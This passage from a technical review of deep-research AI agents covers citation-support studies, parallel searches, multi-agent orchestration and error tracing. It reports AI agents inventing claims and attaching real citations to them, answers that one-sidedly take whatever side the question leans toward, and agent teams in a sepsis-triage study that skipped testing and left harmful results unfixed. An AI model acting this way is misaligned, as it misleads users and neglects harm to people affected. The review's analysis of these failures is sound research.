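| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. A working link to a page on the right topic is therefore weak evidence that the claim is correct.

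Some features of the method probably make support look worse than it is. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding uncited sentences, although the model may have meant it only for the last one. The judge also considers each cited page separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages and cites both may not be fully supported by either. On the other hand, the program only tests sentences with citations, so it misses unsupported claims that have none.

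The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper mentions. The models' success rates at producing a cited report (83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, for example) fit 30 questions per model and are impossible with 130.

### Does more searching weaken citations?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The rates of working links and relevant sources stayed high at every setting, but the share of citations that supported their claims fell.

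| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The researchers suggest that the models become overloaded with information. They don't say how many citations each percentage is based on, and with two tool calls there may have been very few. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, and Claude's 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. The 95% confidence intervals would then be about 52–92% for GPT-5.4 and 38–96% for Claude. Claude's interval would include the 57.9% it scored with 150 calls, so its whole decline could be due to chance.

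The decline for GPT-5.4 is more convincing. If all three checks covered the same citations, its percentages are only possible with at least 98 citations at 10 calls and at least 120 at 150 calls. If those citations are independent, a fall from 46% to 17% is too large to be chance. But citations from the same report are not fully independent, so a few bad reports could have a large effect. Between 10 and 100 calls, the decline was only nine points.

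The paper also doesn't specify how much of each page the judge of factual support saw. It states that the judge of relevance received only the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, and it describes both judges as receiving the page's retrieved content. If the same limit applied to both, the judge of factual support would have rejected correct claims based on later parts of a page. An agent that searches longer may use more details from late in long documents, so the limit could produce a decline even if the citations were equally good.

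To settle this, someone would need to give the judge whole pages, report the number of citations and ask the same questions at every setting. Until then, the experiment gives some reason to suspect that very long searches weaken GPT-5.4's citations. It doesn't show that an agent should stop after two calls, since an agent that searches so little may leave out much of the answer.

### Unsupported statements and one-sided answers

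Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, compared every statement in an answer with every source it listed. They put 303 questions to public search and deep research products in versions available in August 2025. For each answer, they made one table of which statements cite which sources and another of which sources actually support which statements. Two measures come from comparing these tables:

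citation accuracy = citations that support their statement / all citations

citation thoroughness = citations that support their statement / all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it

In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, so its citation accuracy (the same measure as citation precision) is 4/7. Its sources support its statements in ten places, and the correct citations cover four of these, so its thoroughness is 4/10. A statement counts as unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it, whether or not it has a citation.

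| Deep research product | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| You.com | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

The share of unsupported statements is calculated only from statements that the judge considered relevant to the question. For Perplexity, these were about 7 of the 30 statements in an average answer. Its answers had about six citations each, and more than half were correct, so most of the correct citations must belong to statements that the 97.5% figure doesn't cover. The figure therefore doesn't mean that almost everything in a Perplexity report lacked support.

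Some numbers also need checking. GPT-5 has the same score, 87.5%, for relevant statements, necessary sources and citation thoroughness, and its 12.5% for unsupported statements is exactly 100% minus that score. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, while the table has 50.3%. The researchers could not read roughly 15% of the source pages, and the judge's decisions on support had only a 0.62 correlation with human annotators' decisions. The results are good evidence that listing sources doesn't guarantee they support the claims, but they are too uncertain to rank the products.

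The last column covers the 168 questions about debated issues, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counts as one-sided if it has no statements in favor or no statements against. The test is lenient, because a single sentence on the other side is enough to pass, yet the products failed it on more than half the questions. GPT-5 argued for whichever side the question leaned toward. That may be what a user who asks why something is true wants, but it means two users could come away with opposite conclusions.

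Citation checks don't detect this problem. Every claim in a one-sided answer can have a page that supports it.

### Google's AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied much shorter answers. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an AI Overview. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the cited pages. It found that 11.0% were unsupported:

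- For 7.0%, no cited page that the researchers could read mentioned the claim.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

Some of these claims may have been supported by pages on social media and video sites, which the researchers did not collect. If every missing or contradicted claim in an overview that cited such a site were supported there, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, because a page that contradicts a claim still does so even if a video agrees with it. If only the missing claims were supported there, the share would be about 6.7%.

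Timing also affected the results, because the pages cited for weather searches had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category matched, compared with 95% in health. Many of the mismatched temperatures were probably correct when Google showed them.

The definition of support was fairly loose, however. One overview said the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m., but the source gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. The researchers labeled this claim "vague" and counted it as supported. If all the vague claims counted as unsupported, the rate would be 15.4%.

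Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too lenient. Xu and colleagues also found that a source's credibility had little to do with how well it supported the claim, so citations to reputable websites still need checking.

The 11% doesn't show that Google cites more carefully than the models that Onweller and colleagues tested. The studies differ in what counts as support:

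| Study | What it checked | Where support could come from | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Each sentence with each of its citations | The one cited page | 23–61%, frontier models |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Each statement relevant to the question | Any listed source | 12.5–97.5%, products in the table above |
| Xu and colleagues | Each separate claim | Any page cited in the overview | 11% |

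A claim with the wrong citation fails the first test but can pass the other two. Such claims are common. Amani and colleagues found that only 30–46% of claims were supported by the citation right after them, while 14–53% were supported by pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited.

### A report with 40 citations

In a report with 40 citations, a hallucination rate of 1–2% would produce an average of less than one invented URL, and a rate of 3–13% would produce about one to five.

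Many more citations would fail the last check, which is whether the page supports the claim. At the rates Onweller and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.5, about 39 of the 40 links would work, 38 would lead to a relevant page and 31 would support the claim. At GPT-5.4's rates, 37 would lead to a relevant page and only 19 would support the claim, but a program that only tests links would find no errors because all 40 would work.

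Even a good system is unlikely to produce a fully correct report. If each of a report's 40 citations independently had a 77% chance of supporting its claim, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 35,000. At 98% per citation, it would be 45%. As with the long tables, these figures are only a rough guide.

Checking a few citations at random helps less than it might seem. If m of the 40 citations are checked and k are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is

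1 − C(40 − k, m) / C(40, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. With nine wrong citations, checking five finds at least one error 74% of the time. With four wrong, it does so 43% of the time, and checking ten raises this to 70%. Finding one error shows that the report needs more checking, but the others remain in it. A random sample is useful for comparing two systems. To make one report safe to use, it is better to start with the claims where an error would matter most.

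### A checking routine

The following routine checks numbers, dates and names first because readers tend to copy them, an error in one can change the conclusion, and a program can search for them on the page. None of these studies shows that models get them wrong more often than other details.

1. Save the text of each page when the agent reads it, along with the time. This avoids the problem with the weather pages and shows whether the agent received the whole page or only an extract.

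2. Test every address. Replace a stale address with its archived copy. If an address has no archived copy, look for it in the trace. When the search engine returned it or the agent opened it, the page probably existed. Otherwise, search for the page's title and remove the citation if nothing turns up. Open blocked pages in a normal browser before deciding that they don't exist.

3. Split each sentence into separate claims and list the numbers, dates and names in each one. In the Shannon example, "April 30, 1916" and "Petoskey" are two things to check.

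4. Search the saved page for each item. One AI Overview said that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a ticket seller that none of the cited pages mentioned. A search for "AXS" would have revealed this immediately. The program should allow for different formats, such as "1.4 million" and "1,400,000", and a person or an LLM judge should look at any item it can't find.

5. Read the passage around each match. The number may belong to another year, group or row of a table, as in the Oscars example. Check the unit and what the number measures too.

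6. Check the relation between the names. "Artemis II" and "Moon" both appear on the cited pages, but "orbits" is wrong. Words such as "not", "signed", "ratified", "caused" and "all" need the same attention. This step requires reading, so start with the claims that the report's conclusion depends on.

7. Correct what fails. First look for support among the other pages the agent retrieved, since the claim may be right and only the citation wrong. If there is none, narrow the claim to what the page states or remove it. Deleting only the citation would leave an unsupported claim in the report. In Chaganti's tests, automatic repairs raised the share of cited claims with support, but they also lost citations to relevant papers, so a builder should check that a repair hasn't removed a needed part of the answer.

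8. Run the checks again on every sentence that changed. If the question is about a debated issue, also search for the strongest evidence on the other side.

A builder can automate steps 1 to 4 for all 40 citations and use an LLM judge to sort the rest. The judge should see the whole page, or at least the passages around the matches, and quote the words that support the claim. A program can then confirm that the quotation appears on the saved page.

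## Splitting the work among parallel searches and agents

The agent that Lin and colleagues tested took about 25 minutes to answer an average BrowseComp question when it made one tool call per step. Running calls or agents in parallel is faster, but each one works without the others' latest results, and the orchestrator, or the agent that made the calls, has to combine the results afterwards.

### Three calls per step

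Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, on the first 100 BrowseComp questions. Before each step, a message told the agent how many tool calls to make. With a limit of 100 steps, the results were:

| | One call per step | Three calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 66% | 68% |
| Cost of 100 questions | $102.50 | $65.70 |
| Average time per question | 1,523 seconds | 904 seconds |
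| Average number of steps | 45.7 | 23.8 |

The two-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. On 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is almost 7 points if the two sets of results are independent. Both versions answered the same questions, so the true standard error may be smaller, but probably not small enough to make two points meaningful. The savings of 36% in cost and 41% in time are much larger and are consistent with the drop in the number of steps.

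The three-call agent made more calls, roughly 70 per question compared with 45. It was still cheaper because it took fewer steps, and at each step the model writes one thought, however many calls follow, and processes its whole context again.

Lin and colleagues also ran the parallel agent on all of BrowseComp, where it scored 62.2%. They compare this with the 54.9% OpenAI reported for GPT-5 at high effort. But the two agents had different tools and instructions, and they didn't run the one-call version on the full set, so the comparison can't show whether parallel calls caused the gap.

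Open models gained less. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 38% to 39% and needed a third fewer steps. Qwen3-235B went from 8% to 11%, but its average run grew from 18.5 steps to 52.1, so parallel calls do not always shorten a run.

### Why parallel calls might improve answers

Lin and colleagues read traces and suggest three ways parallel calls could raise accuracy. They give an example of each but did not count how often any of them occurred.

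The first is a better choice of sources. One question asked what percentage of parliamentary seats in Northern Africa women held in 2021, according to the United Nations. The one-call agent took 22.25% from a database. The three-call agent found several sources and chose the UN's Statistical Yearbook, which gives 24.3%, the expected answer. The researchers call the database unofficial, but the agent's answer describes it as the UN's own data on its development goals. Both figures may therefore come from the UN, in which case the agent should have reported both.

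Redundant calls can also expose a bad tool result. In the Virginia Tech case described earlier, the one-call agent accepted tuition fees that a tool had made up. The three-call agent asked for the information in several ways and got invented answers that did not match. It concluded that the tool was unreliable, searched again and found the correct fees. This worked because the invented answers differed. If the tool had made up the same plausible figure each time, repetition would have made that figure look more reliable.

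The third is simpler queries, as in the soccer example, where the agent replaced one overloaded query with separate searches for each referee.

### Where more width did not help

The researchers varied both the number of calls per step and the maximum number of steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Calls per step | Limit of 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
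| 1 | 44 | 55 | 60 | 66 |
| 2 | 45 | 62 | 63 | 68 |
| 3 | 48 | 68 | 66 | 68 |
| 5 | 53 | 65 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 56 | 67 | 65 | 63 |

With only ten steps, every increase in calls per step helped. With 100 steps, the agents that made five or eight calls per step did no better than the one-call agent, and possibly did worse. Each score is based on 100 questions, so the pattern across a column is better evidence than the difference between any two scores.

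In the table, calls also seem to help more when the agent can react to earlier results. The agent with eight calls per step and a limit of ten steps made about 70 calls and got 56% right. The agent with three calls per step also made about 70, but spread them over 24 steps and got 68% right. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the first agent had to answer when it reached its limit and the second could usually stop when it was ready.

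This would favor making more calls per step early on and fewer later. Lin and colleagues tried a schedule with three calls per step for the first 25 steps, two for the next 25 and one after that. It scored 74%, compared with 68% for three calls throughout and 63% for the reverse schedule, which started with one call. An agent that chose its own number of calls scored 72%. However, runs on the decreasing schedule averaged 23.5 steps, so many ended before the first reduction and had the same instructions as the agent with three calls throughout. Much of the six-point gain over that agent could therefore be chance.

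### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a post from June 2025, describes the best-known example of an orchestrator with subagents. The orchestrator saves its research plan outside its context because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. After reading the subagents' reports, it decides whether to start more subagents.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic's post does not give either score, so the rise could be, for example, from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%.

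Anthropic's single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so moving from one agent to several nearly quadrupled token use. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. In its analysis of BrowseComp results, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. This correlation doesn't show how much a larger token budget would help with any one question. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

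### Architecture or spending?

To separate the two, researchers have to give a single agent as much to spend as the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every arrangement the same maximum number of iterations in total, so each member of a team had fewer than an agent working alone. On BrowseComp-Plus, the average results were:

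| Arrangement | Correct | Change relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 31.8% | |
| Orchestrator with subagents | about 32% | +0.2% |
| Agents that discuss their findings with each other | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Separate agents, outputs joined together | about 21% | −35% |

The orchestrator gained almost nothing once the single agent had the same allowance. The poor result in the last row is no surprise, because the program simply joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. (Comparing or voting on complete answers is a different method, which the next section covers.)

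BrowseComp-Plus may also be a hard case for an orchestrator, because each question has one short answer and what the agent finds first often determines what it should look for next. On a set of financial analysis tasks, the orchestrator design beat the single agent by 80.8%. On a planning task set in Minecraft, it did 50.3% worse than the single agent, partly because it assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

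Even here, only the maximum number of iterations was equal. A system can use fewer than its maximum, and iterations vary in length. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) shows how hard it is to match budgets fairly. On one test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone beat a chain of agents when both had a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens (55.1% against 50.7%). With a budget of 100 tokens, the chain won by 46.2% to 33.3%, but it also wrote nearly four times as many visible words. The researchers matched the budgets they requested because they could not reliably measure how many thinking tokens the models had used.

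*SwarmBench* (2026) compares a single agent with a team at the same dollar cost. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the single agent and the team's orchestrator, a larger budget improved the single agent's results on most tasks, but the team still did better on three of the four. The orchestrator could delegate work to helpers with different strengths, so part of the team's lead may have come from other models.

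*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to everyday deep research. It compares a single agent with four multi-agent methods on Deep Research Bench II, which scores reports by the share of an expert's criteria they meet. SAIGE is the researchers' own method. The token counts are totals for the whole test, in millions.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score | Tokens read / written | GPT-5.6 Luna, score | Tokens read / written |
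|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51.5 | 2,805 / 7 | 52.8 | 3,023 / 9 |
| SAIGE | 55.2 | 2,745 / 20 | 55.7 | 2,891 / 25 |
| TDAG | 54.4 | 3,895 / 23 | 54.2 | 3,404 / 26 |
| DynTaskMAS | 53.4 | 3,240 / 21 | 54.1 | 3,250 / 25 |
| GoA | 48.4 | 3,816 / 23 | 50.9 | 3,672 / 25 |

SAIGE scored about three to four points higher than the single agent on both DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Luna, though the researchers give no margins of error. If a token read costs a quarter as much as a token written, SAIGE cost about the same as the single agent on DeepSeek and slightly less on GPT-5.6 Luna. Many providers charge less for text that the model has read before. With that discount, SAIGE would cost more than the single agent because it writes more. GoA, the method with the most elaborate coordination, did worse than the single agent with both models.

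These comparisons suggest that dividing the work can give a modest gain on broad research at a similar cost. The gains over a single agent on BrowseComp-Plus and Deep Research Bench II were all below 10%. A team can do much better when the work divides well, as in financial analysis, where the gain was 80.8%. Anthropic's 90.2% gain could therefore come from extra spending, from a test with many questions that suit a team, or from both.

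### Which questions divide well

Yuan and colleagues also explain why some tasks suit subagents. They draw a run as a graph in which each step is a point, and an arrow connects an earlier step to a later one if the later step would go noticeably worse without the earlier one. A "bridge" is an arrow whose removal would split the graph in two. One agent can do all the steps on one side of a bridge and pass a single result to the other side.

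In the ICSE question from the section on coverage, finding the deadline for panels doesn't depend on finding the deadline for tutorials once an agent has the list of tracks. An orchestrator that divides the work before it has that list will have to guess the tracks. A question with five conditions on one unknown person is hard to divide well, because each discovery changes which candidates the other searches should examine.

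Splitting at a bridge can also save tokens. If every step adds c tokens to the context and the model rereads the context at each later step, a run of T steps rereads

c × T(T − 1) / 2

tokens. With 60 steps of 1,000 tokens each, this is 1.77 million. Three agents with 20 steps each would reread 570,000 in total, plus whatever they pass to each other. Anthropic's teams used more tokens than single agents because they did more work, which outweighed this saving.

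The saving also disappears when there are too many agents. When SAIGE's maximum was raised from four agents to six, its score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 55.2 to 53.7, and the number of tokens it read more than doubled. Letting subagents create their own subagents did not help either. On coding tasks, where steps depend heavily on each other, the single agent beat nearly every multi-agent method.

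The orchestrator's context also limits how many agents can report to it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) expresses this limit as N × m ≤ W, where N is the number of agents, m is the length of each agent's message and W is the size of the context that receives them. Forty reports of 5,000 tokens each would fill a 200,000-token context, leaving no room for the orchestrator's own output. Beyond the limit, according to the paper's theory, more agents dilute the useful information. Shorter reports would make room but leave out more detail.

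### Waiting for the slowest agent

An orchestrator that waits for all its subagents can go no faster than the slowest one. If each subagent has a probability p of being slow, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n subagents delays the run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, the chance is 14% for three subagents, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

Suppose a subagent normally takes two minutes but, independently of the others, has a 5% chance of taking ten. Ten subagents would take 24 minutes on average if they ran one after another, and 5.2 minutes if they ran in parallel. But in about four parallel runs out of ten, the user would wait ten minutes instead of two, because at least one subagent would be slow.

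One remedy is to continue once nine of the ten subagents have reported. The run is then delayed only if two or more are slow, which has a 9% chance of happening. The orchestrator must mark the missing part as open in its coverage table, or the answer will look complete when it isn't. This remedy helps much less if the subagents are slow for a shared reason, such as an overloaded search engine.

Anthropic's 2025 system waited for each group of subagents to finish. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's post, the orchestrator could not redirect subagents while they worked, and a single subagent could block the whole run. The Decoder reported that Anthropic wanted agents to work without waiting for each other but had not yet solved the resulting coordination and error-handling problems.

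Parallel tool calls have the same problem on a smaller scale. Judging by the average times and step counts in Lin and colleagues' tests, a step with three calls took about 38 seconds and a step with one call took about 33. The three-call agent finished sooner only because it took half as many steps.

Some work cannot run in parallel, which limits how much time parallel agents can save. Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, reported that running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. Five subagents with three tools each could at best do the work that can be split 15 times as fast. A 90% cut in total time would then require that planning, writing and other work that can't be split make up less than 4% of the original run. The 90% is therefore a best case, and a question with a long chain of dependent steps will gain far less.

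A failed subagent is worse than a slow one because its work may be lost. According to ZenML, Anthropic's system saves progress at regular points so that a run can resume where it broke off. The system also tells the agent when a tool is failing so that the agent can try another approach.

### Rate limits

Search engines and model providers limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. They reject the rest, usually with a "too many requests" error. These limits put a floor under the duration of a run:

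shortest possible time = number of requests / requests allowed per minute

If ten subagents each make 15 searches and the search engine allows 60 per minute, the searches take at least two and a half minutes, however many agents run at once. If ten users start such a run at the same time and share the limit, the last to finish waits at least 25 minutes.

Rejected requests can also damage the answer, because an agent that treats an error as an empty result may conclude that no evidence exists. Websites also limit requests, and several subagents opening pages on one site may exceed its limit. The tests of cited addresses showed that a page that returns the resulting error usually still exists.

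A builder should therefore record rejected requests separately from searches that found nothing, and have the software retry them after random delays. If every subagent waits exactly ten seconds, they will all hit the limit again together. A shared queue works better than a separate limit for each subagent, since it can also prioritize the subagent that is holding up the run.

### Duplicated searches and vague instructions

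The model plans all the queries in a fan-out together, so it can make them different. Subagents can't see each other's queries, and how well they divide the work depends on their instructions.

Early versions of Anthropic's orchestrator gave its subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". ZenML reports that in one run, one subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that early agents also started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist.

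Anthropic responded with rules for how much effort each task gets. Finding a simple fact gets one agent and 3–10 tool calls, and a comparison gets two to four subagents with 10–15 calls each. Complex research may get more than ten subagents, each with its own area. Lecture slides from UT Austin give an example of a better instruction. It specifies the kind of source to use, limits the subagent to five claims, requires a URL and supporting passage for each, excludes a side topic, and ends the search after three sources.

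For the ICSE question, a subagent's instructions might be: "Find the submission deadlines for panels and tutorials at ICSE 2002. Use the conference's own pages. For each deadline, return the date, the URL and the sentence that states it. If a page gives no date, list the pages you checked."

A builder can measure duplication from the trace:

duplicate share = 1 − distinct pages opened / all pages opened

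If three subagents open 30 pages between them and 21 are distinct, the duplicate share is 30%. Repeat visits are useful when a page failed to load the first time, as in the Virginia Tech case, or when another agent is deliberately checking the first one's work. Accidental duplication costs money, and the orchestrator may count two reports based on the same page as independent confirmation unless it compares their URLs.

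### Errors passed between agents

When a final report contains a false or badly cited sentence, a builder needs to know which agent to fix. Hirsch and colleagues developed a method for identifying that agent and applied it to three open systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. In all three, one component condenses web pages, subagents write notes from the results and an orchestrator produces the report. MS-Agent also has a separate agent that drafts the chapters.

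The method compares each sentence an agent writes with the input that agent received, instead of the original web pages. An LLM judge then sorts any error into one of the four types from the previous section:

1. Find every passage in the input that supports the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. Remove the passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
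3. Look for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, it is an uncited output.
4. Keep only passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't fully support it, its citations are insufficient.

The traces contained examples of all four errors:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | A subagent invented a scheduling feature for Google's Kubernetes service, with commands to run it, and cited the real documentation |
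| Uncited input | The orchestrator used an uncited remark about attention mechanisms from a subagent's notes |
| Uncited output | The orchestrator paraphrased Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the citation in its notes |
| Insufficient citations | A subagent wrote that PwC's $1 billion AI investment was 0.5% of its annual fee income and cited only a press release that lacks the percentage |

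The method traces a bad sentence in the final report to its source by first checking the agent that wrote it. If that agent made no mistake, the method checks the agent that supplied the supporting passages, and so on until it finds an error.

One such trail began with a summary of search results about the US Space Force, which included the claim that a new office would put its tracking data into databases shared with civilian users. None of the retrieved pages contained this claim. A subagent repeated it and attached URLs. The orchestrator then summarized the subagent's notes correctly and kept the citations. The report's links would lead to real articles about the office, and a reader would have to read them to notice that the claim was missing.

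### Which agents make mistakes

The next table gives the share of sampled sentences or extracts with an error. A dash means the researchers did not test such a component in that system.

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Subagent's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
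| Chapter drafts | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

As the previous section noted, components that handled one page at a time did best. In MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano summarized each page and made one error in 110 sentences, while the stronger GPT-5 mini combined the summaries into notes and made errors in nearly half. The page summaries have an advantage because the method automatically credits them with the page they came from, so they can hardly have a citation error. But it also credits the notes with their listed sources, and 92% of the errors in the notes were hallucinations, so combining sources does seem harder than summarizing one.

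Model strength also matters. TrajectoryKit used the small open model gpt-oss-20b for every role, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. AI-Q used GPT-5.2 as the orchestrator and a much smaller Nvidia model for the subagents. Hirsch and colleagues did not swap the models between roles, so they can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task.

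*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) varied the models, and its results seem to support using small subagents. An orchestrator with 8 billion parameters that reasoned before acting scored 23.0 on GAIA, a test for general assistants, when its subagents had 1.7 billion parameters, and 23.6 when they had 32 billion. But GAIA scores depend only on a short final answer, so weak subagents could make the citations in a long report much worse without affecting such a score.

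In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports originated with the orchestrator, even though the subagents made errors more than twice as often. The orchestrator's share was 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. Many of the subagents' errors never reached the final report because the orchestrator didn't use those sentences. The method traces each error back from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a subagent invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore overstates the share of errors that a perfect orchestrator would eliminate.

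About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the other 30% were hallucinations. These shares are approximate because the judge's labels matched human labels on 76% of the 50 sentences that both labeled.

### Two attempts at a fix

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. The first replaced the subagents' notes with extracts from the pages they cited, so the orchestrator worked from the system's most reliable material. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information. The table shows the results with standard errors.

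| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Page extracts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both gains in recall are only about as large as the standard error of the difference (5.7 points for the extracts and 5.0 for the instruction, if the runs are independent), though the researchers call them substantial. The gain in precision from using extracts is more convincing, at 1.8 standard errors. All versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a clearer result, but the paper doesn't report one.

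There is better evidence that the added instruction changed the orchestrator's behavior. Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of its errors. All citation errors together fell only from 70% to 60% of its errors, so other kinds of citation error took up a larger share. The orchestrator may have started citing sources for sentences it would previously have left uncited, but not always enough of them.

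Anthropic uses an approach similar to the page extracts. According to ZenML, Anthropic's subagents can save their work in files and send the orchestrator a short reference, so that details don't have to pass through several rounds of summarizing. Saving quotations and URLs this way also provides the records needed for the citation checks in the previous section. However, the orchestrator's context gets longer whenever it opens the files.

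### When no agent checks the whole answer

Agents in a team may also check less than an agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Claude models on software and consulting tasks. These tasks aren't web research, but teams of web-search agents could easily fail in the same way.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money. The researchers compared one agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message each other.

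With Claude Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A builder therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model performs as a single agent or from results on a different task.

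The researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Team members tended to stay within their own assignments, even when they saw a problem that a single agent would have dealt with, a pattern psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

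Across the models, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task was 24.1 points. A statistical analysis estimated how much would remain if teams and single agents had behaved alike:

| Behavior taken into account | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

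The three behaviors account for 84% of the gap. The largest drop comes with the last one, which suggests that noticing a problem helps little if no agent acts on it. This analysis relies on correlations, though, and the researchers did not randomly assign agents to test or skip testing. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and a group chat helped only some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole program and for one programmer to be responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file.

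The results suggest that clear boundaries stop subagents from duplicating work but also give them a reason to ignore anything outside their part. A subagent looking for the panels deadline at ICSE might find a page that lists a ninth track and not report it, because its instructions mention only panels. Builders can limit what a subagent searches for and still tell it to report anything that affects the rest of the answer.

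One agent should also be responsible for the finished answer, with the power to reopen a part and order new searches. The studies above did not test such an agent on web research. A builder can test one by adding a page to the search results that one subagent will read and that contradicts another subagent's part of the answer. The trace will show whether the subagent reports the contradiction and whether any agent then resolves it.

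## Asking several instances the same question

Instances given the same question, model and tools often return different answers. A builder can combine those answers into a better one, or treat the disagreement as a warning that any single answer was partly luck. Both uses fail when all the instances make the same mistake.

### How much repeated runs differ

In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions that call for a list. In July 2026, they put each question to each product 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, for 60,000 responses in total. Two responses to the same request named a different first item 32% of the time. Their average overlap (items in both lists as a share of all items in either) was 0.60.

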